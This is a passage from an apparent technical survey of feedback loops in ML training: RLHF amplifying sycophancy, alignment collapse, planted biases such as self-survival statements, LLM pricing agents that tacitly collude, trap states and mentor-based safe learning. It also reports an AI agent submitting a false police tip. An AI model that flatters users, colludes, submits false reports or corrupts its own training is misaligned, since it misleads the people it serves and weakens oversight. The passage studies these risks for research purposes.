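Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a learned reward makes sycophancy worse. Weak optimisation does so if answers that agree with a user's false belief get higher rewards on average than answers that correct it. If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), agreement rises to 54%. The same training would raise agreement from 1% to less than 3%, so the effect is much smaller in a model that already puts high probability on the correct answer. The proposed fix subtracts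 just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy rising above its original level.

### When a model writes its own training comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the second, developers train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In iterated RLHF, the new policy writes the answers for the next set of comparisons, so it influences what the next reward model learns.

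Developers repeat RLHF with fresh comparisons because a policy tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, and the new comparisons should correct those errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports this with simulations in which the policy exploited the reward model's errors less from one iteration to the next, though the gains levelled off after three iterations.

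Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how the correction can fail. Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed. But each answer also changes the next reward model, which adds a second term to the policy's true objective that they call *parameter steering*. Without this term, the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce the errors, which they call *alignment collapse*.

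Their remedy restores an approximation of the missing term. In the simplest version, an answer's score r becomes

r − γ(r − U)s,

where U is the answer's true value, γ sets the strength of the correction, and s measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score. Suppose one answer scores 8 but is worth 5, another scores 7 and is worth 7, and γs is 0.5 for both. Standard training picks the first. The correction lowers its score to 6.5, so the second wins.

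Nobody knows U in practice, so a second version estimates the error from how the score changed between the last two reward models. The researchers tested both versions on a policy with about a billion parameters. Another model compared the answers to 817 questions with those from standard iterated RLHF. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences won 63.22% of comparisons, and the practical version won 54.63%. Only the second comparison fairly tests a method developers could deploy, because the first version had extra information when choosing answers. In smaller experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger reward model helped substantially. This may explain why iteration works well in some studies and badly in others.

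Gauthier and colleagues' remedy makes the policy account for its later effects, whereas context swapping keeps a learner from benefiting from them. They can do this safely because their preference labels come from a fixed source that the policy can't influence, so an overrated answer should eventually lose its high score. If the labels came from users whose judgement the policy could change, a policy that accounted for all its later effects would also benefit from changing that judgement.

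### Biases that come with good answers

A policy can distort the comparisons even when training gives it no credit for later effects. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model to write better answers when they contained the word "AI" than when they didn't. A comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't; the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human judges' choices showed a similar pattern.

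RLHF then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The researchers also trained brand promotion, sexist claims and statements favouring the model's own survival into the better answers, and selecting the best of several answers amplified these too. Reward models from elsewhere had no preference for the word itself but still amplified it, because the answers containing it were better.

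Iterated RLHF suppressed the bias by the fifth round. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained the word, so the comparisons no longer favoured it. However, quality also improved more slowly. Two of three specialised reward models limited the bias with a similar loss in quality, and the third did not limit it. Hahm and colleagues also propose a detector that looks for two separate clusters of answers with different rewards, but it has a false-positive rate of 56%. Despite the name "tampering", the researchers created the link between bias and quality themselves, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training.

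### Preferences that collapse or cycle

Even accurate comparisons can produce extreme behaviour when the policy's output feeds back into training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training method that is meant to keep the policy close to a reference policy. Each update multiplies an answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(βw), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here w is the answer's chance of beating one drawn from the comparison pool, and β is the strength of the update.

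Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The difference in w is 0.1 whatever mix of the two answers the pool contains, so with β = 1 each update multiplies the odds of A by e^0.1 (about 1.105). With a fixed reference that gives both answers equal probability, A's share stays at 52.5%. If developers instead reset the reference to the latest policy after each round, A's share reaches 73% after 10 rounds and 99% after 50. By then the 40% who prefer B almost never get it, even though people answered every comparison honestly.

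Preferences can also form a cycle, in which answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each preferred answer wins its comparison 70% of the time and all comparisons come from the current policy, a fixed reference keeps the balanced policy stable up to a β of about 8.7. If the reference is always the latest policy, the balanced policy is unstable for any positive β, and the policy keeps circling between the answers.

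Let α be the weight of the latest policy in the reference, from 0 to 1, and λ the share of comparison answers that come from it. Chen and colleagues prove that the process always converges if

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P holds the chance that each answer beats each other one, and the norm measures how far these chances are from even. The left-hand side plays the same role as the contraction factor ρ. Developers can lower it by anchoring to a fixed reference, making weaker updates or mixing in answers from other sources.

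Chen and colleagues tested the theory on preference tables built from human ratings of real answers. Of these tables, 118 had cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order. Stronger feedback generally increased oscillation in the tables with cycles and concentration in the consistent ones. The cycles may come partly from the method used to build the tables, which compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality. The researchers also applied the update formula directly to the tables instead of retraining a language model.

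### Which changes are illegitimate

People's preferences would change even without a recommender, and some changes that a system causes are welcome, such as when a viewer comes to enjoy documentaries after seeing a few good ones. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them as they are. They usually prefer removing the incentive to change people, since a system that preserved preferences might block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

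Any penalty on preference shifts needs a standard for which shifts are acceptable. Initial preferences are a poor standard, because all learning would then count as damage. Carroll and colleagues use the random feed, which allows for some change. But a random feed also influences people, and few would choose to develop their tastes that way. They present it as a rough substitute for users who could see all the content and choose freely, and they accept that the penalty will sometimes treat harmless shifts as suspect.

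*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the difficulty by replacing the single reward function of a Markov decision process with a family of them, one for each state of a person's preferences. Suppose a viewer values gossip at 4 and documentaries at 6, but after a month of gossip values gossip at 9 and documentaries at 2. The month was a success by the new preferences but a loss by the old ones. The data don't determine which preferences should count, and the paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in such settings.

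In some cases, this choice makes no difference. If a chatbot falsely tells a traveller that their booking succeeded, the traveller has no ticket, which is bad by the preferences they had before the conversation and by any they are likely to have afterwards.

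## Several systems retraining on each other's effects

A system that is stable by itself can run away when a second system shares its environment. Suppose two websites each forecast a film's weekly audience, in thousands, and promote the film more when their own forecast is higher. The audience is

y = 1 + 0.6(θ₁ + θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two forecasts. If only one site exists, retraining converges to 2.5. If both start at 0 and retrain every week, their forecasts go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing, because each round multiplies the previous change by 1.2. The only fixed point is −5, which is not a possible audience.

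Testing the sites one at a time would not reveal the problem. If the second site holds its forecast at 0, the first settles at 2.5. If the first then holds at 2.5 while the second retrains, the second settles at 6.25, and the first would next settle at 11.9. Each forecast converges while the other is held fixed, but the two grow without limit as both sites keep retraining. If each site had half the influence, with a coefficient of 0.3, both forecasts would rise from 1 to 1.6 to 1.96 and converge to 2.5. A company therefore can't establish that its system is safe without knowing how strongly other systems affect the same outcome.

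### Stable equilibria and Nash equilibria

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general model of this situation. Each company has its own loss and its own distribution map, which depends on the models all the companies have deployed. In a *stable equilibrium*, every model is the best fit to the data all the models together produce, so retraining changes none of them. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no company could lower its loss by deploying a different model, even counting the effect on its own data. With a single company, these become the stable and optimal models.

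Suppose two ride-hailing companies set prices. Demand at each is 100 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each maximises a score equal to its revenue minus 1.75 times its price squared. In the stable equilibrium both charge 25, because each company retrains on its log as if demand were fixed. In the Nash equilibrium each accounts for the customers its price drives away, and both charge 20. Their combined score is highest when both charge 22.2, because a company that raises its price also sends customers to its rival. Each company scores 1,094 in the stable equilibrium, 1,100 in the Nash equilibrium and 1,111 at the best joint price. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two equilibria compare with the best joint outcome in general.

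Their convergence condition combines the companies' contraction factors. Let ρᵢ be εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ for company i, where εᵢ is the sensitivity of its data to all the models together. If

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1,

there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining converges to it geometrically. For the film sites, each ρᵢ is 0.85 and the combined factor is 1.2.

The guarantee for Nash equilibria requires a combined factor below 1/2 and also monotonicity, a condition that plays the role of convexity for one learner. In an example with competing election forecasters, monotonicity holds if each forecaster's effect on its own data is large enough compared with its rivals' effects. Finding the equilibrium can also be slow, since companies that observe only their losses may need on the order of d²/δ² rounds to bring the expected squared distance from the equilibrium below δ, where d is the total number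 of parameters.

### Who affects whom

The combined factor can be too pessimistic when each system affects only a few others. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) instead uses a matrix with an entry for each pair of systems. Entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how far system i's best fit moves when system j's model moves by one unit. Retraining converges if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the long-run factor by which it multiplies changes each round, is below 1. For the film sites, all four entries are 0.6, so the spectral radius is 1.2.

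Suppose ten systems form a ring in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.9. The combined factor is 2.85, so the earlier condition does not guarantee that retraining converges. Retraining still converges, because a change loses a tenth of its size at each step around the ring, which makes the spectral radius 0.9.

Even in a group that converges, errors can grow large before they shrink. Suppose systems A and B each respond to their own models with a strength of 0.5, and A also affects B with a strength of 5, while B has no effect on A. The spectral radius is 0.5, but an error of 1 in A's model can give B an error of 5 after one round. B's error is still 5 after the second round, and then it starts to shrink.

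A spectral radius above 1 does not prove that a group is unstable, because the matrix records only the size of each effect, not its direction. If high forecasts from the second film site kept people away, the audience would be 1 + 0.6θ₁ − 0.6θ₂. The matrix would be the same, but the two effects would cancel once the sites made the same forecast, and both forecasts would settle at 1 within two rounds.

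Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no general guarantee can hold for spectral radii above 1. They construct noisy environments with a spectral radius of 1 + ε in which every learner's expected excess loss grows linearly for about 1/(2ε) rounds, or 50 rounds when ε is 0.01. Sharing data would not help, since the proof also covers a single learner that sees everything.

The entries are hard to measure. Estimating Γᵢⱼ means working out how one company's best fit would change if another company deployed something else. An outside event that affects both companies can also look like influence between them.

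### From convergence to chaos

The film sites enter runaway feedback because their forecasts are self-fulfilling. When predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction, as traffic forecasts do, the systems can overshoot instead. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several such systems predicting the same outcome. Each model divides a total weight of 1 among several features. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate η sets the size of these updates, and L is the systems' total influence on the outcome.

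Piliouras and Yu prove that the models converge to a stable point, which is also optimal here, if the learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate shared by all the systems, the paper also gives conditions under which the updates become chaotic once L is large enough. Adding more systems can therefore cause chaos even when the shared learning rate is small.

Chaos here means *Li–Yorke chaos*, which requires an uncountable set of starting points where the sequences from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. This setting also has cycles of every length. The updates contain no randomness, but a tiny error in measuring the starting point can grow until long-range prediction is impossible.

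The simulations use two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. With L = 14 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, a weight that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98, and keeps moving erratically for all 100 rounds. The erratic movement persists when the model estimates slopes from small samples, but the weight converges at lower learning rates. The simulations follow one model, but identical models that start together behave the same way because only their total influence matters.

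When the weight is near 0.7, each update multiplies its error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so the weight can settle only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. At L = 14, the learning rate η must be below 0.032. Doubling the number of systems would roughly halve this limit. Smaller steps can't help the film sites, because their target moves away faster than they approach it.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result on stable mixtures to several learners. If every system uses a no-regret method and losses are bounded, the mixture of all their joint deployments is approximately stable, however many systems there are and however strong their influence. Piliouras and Yu's chaos result is compatible with this because they keep the learning rate fixed, while the gradient methods that Farina and Perdomo analyse take smaller steps over time.

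The mixture consists of joint snapshots, so deploying it would require the companies to draw the same past round and each use its model from that round. Competitors may have no way to coordinate like this. As with a single learner, the theorem also allows a runaway that ends at a limit, which for the film sites would be the cinemas' seating capacity.

### Users who choose between services

Systems can also affect each other's data by winning and losing users, which is a form of selective observation. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that tightens its approval threshold and so sends more applicants to other banks.

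*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulates services that compete in this way. Each service starts with a little random data. Users then arrive one at a time and choose a service. Only the chosen service adds the user's record to its training set. A parameter α sets how well users can tell which service will be right for them. At α = 0 they choose at random, and at α = 2 they are about 7 times as likely to choose a given correct service as a given wrong one.

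As α rose, small differences in the starting data led the services to specialise. When four neural networks were trained to recognise five hand postures, each became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. On census income data, one service came to specialise in men and another in women. The services became less accurate on the population as a whole, although testing a service only on its own users could fail to show this.

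In one test on the posture data, users got the most accurate predictions when 16 services competed. With fewer services, users had less choice, and with more, each service had too little data because the total number of users was fixed.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, prove that the total loss over all users never rises if groups of users move towards services with a lower loss and each service updates its model to reduce the loss on its current users. Apart from fragile exceptions, each group uses only one service in every stable outcome. In a simulation based on Californian census data, six racial groups began almost evenly divided among three services that predicted commuting times, and each group ended up with a single service.

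The total loss can still settle far from its minimum. Suppose two services each choose one number, and a user's loss is the squared distance between their service's number and the one they prefer. One group prefers 0, another prefers 1, and each makes up 45% of users. The remaining 10% prefer 5. The average loss is lowest, at 0.225, when one service chooses 0.5 for the two large groups and the other chooses 5. In another stable arrangement, one service chooses 0 for the first group and the other chooses 1.73 for everyone else. No group would gain by switching services, but the average loss is 1.31, nearly six times as high.

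Dean and colleagues find that total loss generally falls as services are added, though some groups end up worse off. Their theory assumes that each service knows its users' average loss exactly. Ginart and colleagues find a limit to this benefit because their services learn from finite samples. The limit probably matters most for small groups, which would soon have too little data to divide among several services.

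### Pricing algorithms

Rival sellers' pricing programs respond to one another through the market. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers that set prices using Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same market. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and buyers can choose either product or neither. The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither seller gains by changing only its own price, and a price of 1.92 would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

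If sales are scaled as in the later study, each seller earns about 22 per period at the competitive price and 34 at the price that maximizes their joint profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn 41. But if the rival then returned to the competitive price for several periods, the cut would lose money overall. The Q-learners reached prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts in roughly this way. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes them returning to the high price after punishing a cut. Nobody had programmed them to collude; they learned from their own profits. Training took so long, however, that economists doubted firms would use such programs.

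The same paper summarises field evidence from German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the increase came from the programs interacting and not just from better estimates of demand. But stations chose whether to adopt the software, and prices alone do not show whether it kept learning. High prices can also arise without mutual learning. The paper cites other findings that when one seller adopts faster pricing technology than its rivals, prices can rise for all of them.

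Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with two copies of GPT-4. Every period, each copy received its own sales and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written earlier. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers tested two wordings, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. The first repeated the importance of profit, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both wordings, but higher with the first. With the first wording, profits came close to the joint maximum, and prices sometimes exceeded the level that would maximise joint profit.

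To test whether concern about price wars helped keep prices up, the researchers restarted the runs from an earlier point and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That copy then set substantially higher prices, which is evidence that the concern did have this effect. The August 2026 version of the study found that the main results also held for GPT-5.2 and for sellers that used different algorithms.

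The Q-learners updated their estimates throughout training, so each one's later data depended on what the other had learned. GPT-4's parameters never changed, so it adapted only through the price history and its notes, and its prices were high from early on. This kind of mutual influence therefore doesn't require retraining, but the experiment can't show whether retraining would make it stronger.

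### Models trained on one another's output

Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the language model's training data so that training could not become a hidden channel between the sellers. They leave open whether such a channel is a realistic concern. Outside an experiment, such a channel exists whenever people publish text that one developer's model wrote and another developer trains on it. Fish and colleagues note that 60% of GPT-3's training data came from the broader web, and that GPT-4's training data also included public internet text.

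Models that train on each other's output can amplify a habit they share. Suppose two models each use a certain phrase 1.5 times as often as their training data do, perhaps because human raters like it. Both first train only on text written by people, then on an equal mix of human text and the other model's output. Over successive rounds, they use the phrase 1.5, 1.88 and then 2.16 times as often as people do, approaching a limit of 3. Each increase is 0.75 times the previous one (1.5 × 0.5). If the other model supplied more than two-thirds of the text, each increase would be larger than the last, and the phrase would keep spreading until something else limited it.

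Neither developer would benefit from filtering out its own model's past output, because its training data contains none. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's matrix, each model has zero effect on itself, and all the feedback passes through the other model. A developer that repeatedly retrained its model while the other stayed fixed would see it settle after one round, even if the system of both models were unstable.

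## Irreversible actions that later training cannot undo

Convergence and regret bounds treat the harm from a bad deployment as temporary. The two film sites could stop their runaway feedback by switching off the forecasts, and audiences would return to their old level. But if a patient dies because a hospital's model predicted death, retraining the model cannot undo the death.

### The low-stakes argument

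In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described conditions under which continual training would be enough to handle distribution shift. His argument is about a system that makes T decisions, and it has four premises.

1. No single decision changes the expected value of the future by more than a small amount, s.
2. Developers can train on the results of each decision before the system has made k more.
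3. The training signal scores each decision by all its expected consequences, assuming that the system decides well from then on.
4. With such scores, the learner's regret grows no faster than √T.

The system's total shortfall, compared with a system that decided well from the start, is therefore of order s · k · √T. Each score is measured from the situation left by earlier decisions and includes everything that follows. The best score available at one decision thus equals the score of the decision before it, so the shortfalls of the individual decisions add up exactly to the total.

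Suppose a decision can cost at most one cent and k is 100. Ignoring constants, the bound is $1,000 over a million decisions, out of a possible $10,000. Over 100 million decisions it is $10,000, out of a possible $1 million. If a single decision could cost $1 million, the bound for a million decisions would be $100 billion, which is too large to be reassuring.

The third premise requires much more than retraining on a log. On the video site that chooses which titles to list first, sensational titles keep ten percentage points more visitors this week but lose fifty points next week, even if the site switches back at once. They look better on a score that covers only this week, but not on the score the premise requires, which also counts later effects. Nobody can calculate such scores exactly, and Christiano accepts that people's expectations about the consequences would have to be used instead.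 The fourth premise has been proved only for convex losses. For neural networks, he relies on an informal argument that the learner only has to match the best model that training could find.

The first premise rules out a system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. Christiano doesn't expect the premise to hold everywhere, but he uses it to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing catastrophes.

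He also points out that great harm is possible without any important decision. A society might have so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. If each of 1,000 steps destroyed 0.1% of what remained, each would look minor, but only 37% would be left at the end. Training would correct the system only if the people scoring the steps recognised them as harmful, and they can't do that if they don't understand what the system is doing. In that case the third premise fails, even though the first still holds.

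### Trap states

A *trap state* is a situation from which no later action can recover the value that was lost. A population that takes months to regain its old habits is not in a trap state, because it recovers with time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which the learner's regret must grow in proportion to the time horizon T.

Standard regret bounds for reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines the *diameter* D of an environment as the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With S states and A actions in each, the regret of the paper's algorithm after T steps is at most of order D · S · √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

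Ignoring constants, with 20 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10, this bound drops below T after about 200,000 rounds. T is the largest possible regret if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a diameter of 1,000, it takes 2 billion rounds. If the learner can never return to some state, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A state that is very hard to leave is therefore almost as bad for the guarantee as a trap. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm's regret must grow at least as fast as √(DSAT) in some environments, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on D.

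Other bounds assume that someone returns the learner to the start after every episode, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a surgical patient. Others compare the learner with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so a learner in a trap counts as a success because no action could improve its outcome. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. External regret also fails to penalize a learner for entering a trap.

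### Two actions, one of them fatal

Kosoy gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 every round, and action B leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in and can find out only by acting.

Let p be the probability that the learner's first action is A. The learner enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so this probability is at least 1/2 in one of them. In the trap it loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds, while the right first action would have lost nothing. Its expected regret in that environment is therefore at least (T − 1)/2.

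Caution doesn't help. Suppose the learner can also wait, which earns 1/2 a round and reveals nothing. If it waits for w rounds and then acts, it has already lost w/2. Averaged over the two environments, it then has an even chance of losing 1 in each of the other T − w rounds. The average loss is

w/2 + (T − w)/2 = T/2,

whatever w is. No algorithm can escape this, just as none could escape the adversary that punished one early move for ever. But here a single hint from someone who knows the safe action would solve the whole problem.

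### What exploration costs

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than low regret. In any environment that a computer could simulate, an *asymptotically optimal* agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached, so falling into a trap doesn't count against it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous. With probability 1, the agent either causes its own destruction or loses the ability to do so, which they call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever.

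The agent has to keep trying every course of action, because no evidence can rule out the possibility that one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In another example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either never gives a reward or gives 1 from some unknown round onward. After trying the second action without reward in round 100, a Bayesian agent assigns only a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give one. Another attempt is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring. It will never discover the better action if there is one, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the alternative.

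### Letting someone else take the risk

Kosoy's learner can delegate any action to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might also take it under every hypothesis still on the list.

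With an effective horizon of H steps, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). A horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the average regret per step and only doubles the number of delegations. The learner can end up performing much better than its adviser, who only has to be right occasionally. The proof covers finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

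Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds protection against failures that nobody has thought of. Its agent considers models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value under those models. Suppose a risky action is worth 0.9 under a model with 97% probability and 0.01 under a model with 3%, while a safe action is worth 0.5 under both. With a 95% threshold, the agent considers only the first model and takes the risky action. With a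 98% threshold, it considers both and takes the safe action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a given class, an agent is very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it if the agent plans for the worst case across models that hold a large enough share of its belief. Designers don't have to list the events they fear, but the calculation is intractable in general, and the true environment has to be among the agent's models. They also warn against relying on a mentor who only watches and steps in, because a mentor who would never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise when an agent begins one.

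### Asking only rarely

Even a low average risk can make catastrophe almost certain over many decisions. With a 0.1% risk per decision, the chance of getting through 3,000 decisions is only 5%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies payoffs instead of adding them. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the product achieved by a mentor, whom the learner can ask for help, minus the learner's own product. The learner never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only by asking what the mentor would do.

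The first result is that worst-case expected regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, then, a learner that does not keep asking for help throughout is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The learner never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. In a typical version of the construction, each wrong guess has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. Over that many wrong guesses, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

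The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. One example is a class with finite VC dimension, provided the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few possibilities. Total regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks the mentor a question can then both approach zero. The algorithm limits how many mistakes it makes by using occasional questions to learn to predict the mentor's actions. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action.

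*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to learners that must also earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the learner and the mentor on the states that each one's own actions lead to, as policy regret does, so a learner that enters a trap in the first round, when the mentor would have avoided it, can have a regret of T − 1 over T rounds. The paper proves that regret and the number of questions to the mentor can both grow more slowly than T.

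The help has to meet demanding conditions. The mentor must answer before the learner acts and must follow a policy that never changes. The mentor must also be almost always safe, since the guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must add a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The learner must also be able to measure that distance, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues note that doing this reliably remains a major open problem.

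They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Over T decisions, the learner asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a learner making a million decisions would ask about 3% of the time with one dimension and 53% with ten. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce this considerably.

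### Losing the means of correction

Some irreversible harm leaves the system's ability to learn intact. The digital lender defrauded by the man with 30 SIM cards may never recover its money, but it has a record of the fraud and can train its next model on that record.

Other actions remove the data that a correction would need. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) studies services whose users tend to leave when the model serves them badly. In one simulation, a classifier starts with similar accuracy for two groups of equal size. By chance, one group ends up slightly smaller, so the next model fits the other group a little better, and more of the smaller group leave. After 500 rounds, the training data contain almost nobody from the smaller group.

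The instability is easy to calculate in a smaller example from the same paper. The model is a single number, one group prefers −1 and the other prefers 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the model and a group's preferred number. Each round, a share e^(−loss) of each group stays, and equal numbers of new users join both groups. When the model is at 0, 37% of each group stays. But any small difference in size between the groups grows by about 10% a round, because retraining moves the model towards the larger group's preference. Eventually the model almost exactly matches that preference, and only about 2% of the other group stays each round.

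Newcomers still supply a little data about the neglected group, so this is not strictly a trap. It could become one if potential newcomers heard about the neglect and stayed away. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no algorithm can control a model's loss on a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the sample. They propose training against the worst reweighting of the data within set limits, which protects any group above a minimum size even if nobody knows who belongs to it. This training has to start while the group is still present. Once the group has left, the operator would have to win former users back or pay for data from elsewhere.

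The system may also change the people who would judge the correction. Suppose doctors have relied for years on a model that rules out ECMO for certain patients. None of them has seen such a patient survive on the treatment, so if the hospital asks them to review the model's refusals, they may well approve them. More opinions from the same doctors would make the model look better supported without testing it. The hospital would need reviewers who had worked without the model, and after enough years, few may be left.

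The theorems on asking for help don't cover this case, because they assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. Christiano's first premise doesn't exclude it either, because it rules out a sudden takeover of training, while judges' standards can shift in steps that are each too small to matter.

### The arithmetic of delay

The number of actions at risk, which is k in the low-stakes argument, is a system's rate of action multiplied by the time people take to detect and correct a fault. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions an hour, its operators need ten days to notice a fault, and retraining takes two more. By then the faulty version has taken 288,000 actions.

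If one in a million of those actions leads to a trap, the chance that at least one does is 25%. Cutting retraining from two days to an hour would lower that chance only to 21%, while noticing the fault after one day instead of ten would lower it to 7%. Faster retraining therefore helps little when most of the delay comes before anyone notices the fault.

Detection can take far longer than ten days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police through a website. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. The incident did not involve a training loop, and the tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. But a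 system taking 1,000 actions an hour would take nearly two million in that time.

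## Language models trained on data that earlier versions shaped

A programmer who uses a language model can influence later models in three ways. When she keeps or deletes code the model wrote, the model's developer can treat her reaction as a reward and train on it. If she publishes code the model wrote, it may become training data for a later model. She may also pick up the model's habits and repeat them in code she writes herself, which later models can learn from too. Filtering out all machine-written text would remove the published model-written code, but not her reactions or the code she wrote herself.

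### Rewards from live users

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains some of its models on users' reactions within hours of receiving them. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so Tab does better by showing nothing when p is below that.

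The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, losing almost no useful suggestions and seeing about 20 fewer useless ones.

This kind of training works best with *on-policy* data, which is data produced by the current version of the model being trained. Each update uses an estimate of how the reward would change if that version's actions became slightly more or less likely. After the update, the existing data come from an older version. Cursor therefore deployed each new version of Tab to users and collected fresh data, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

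In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

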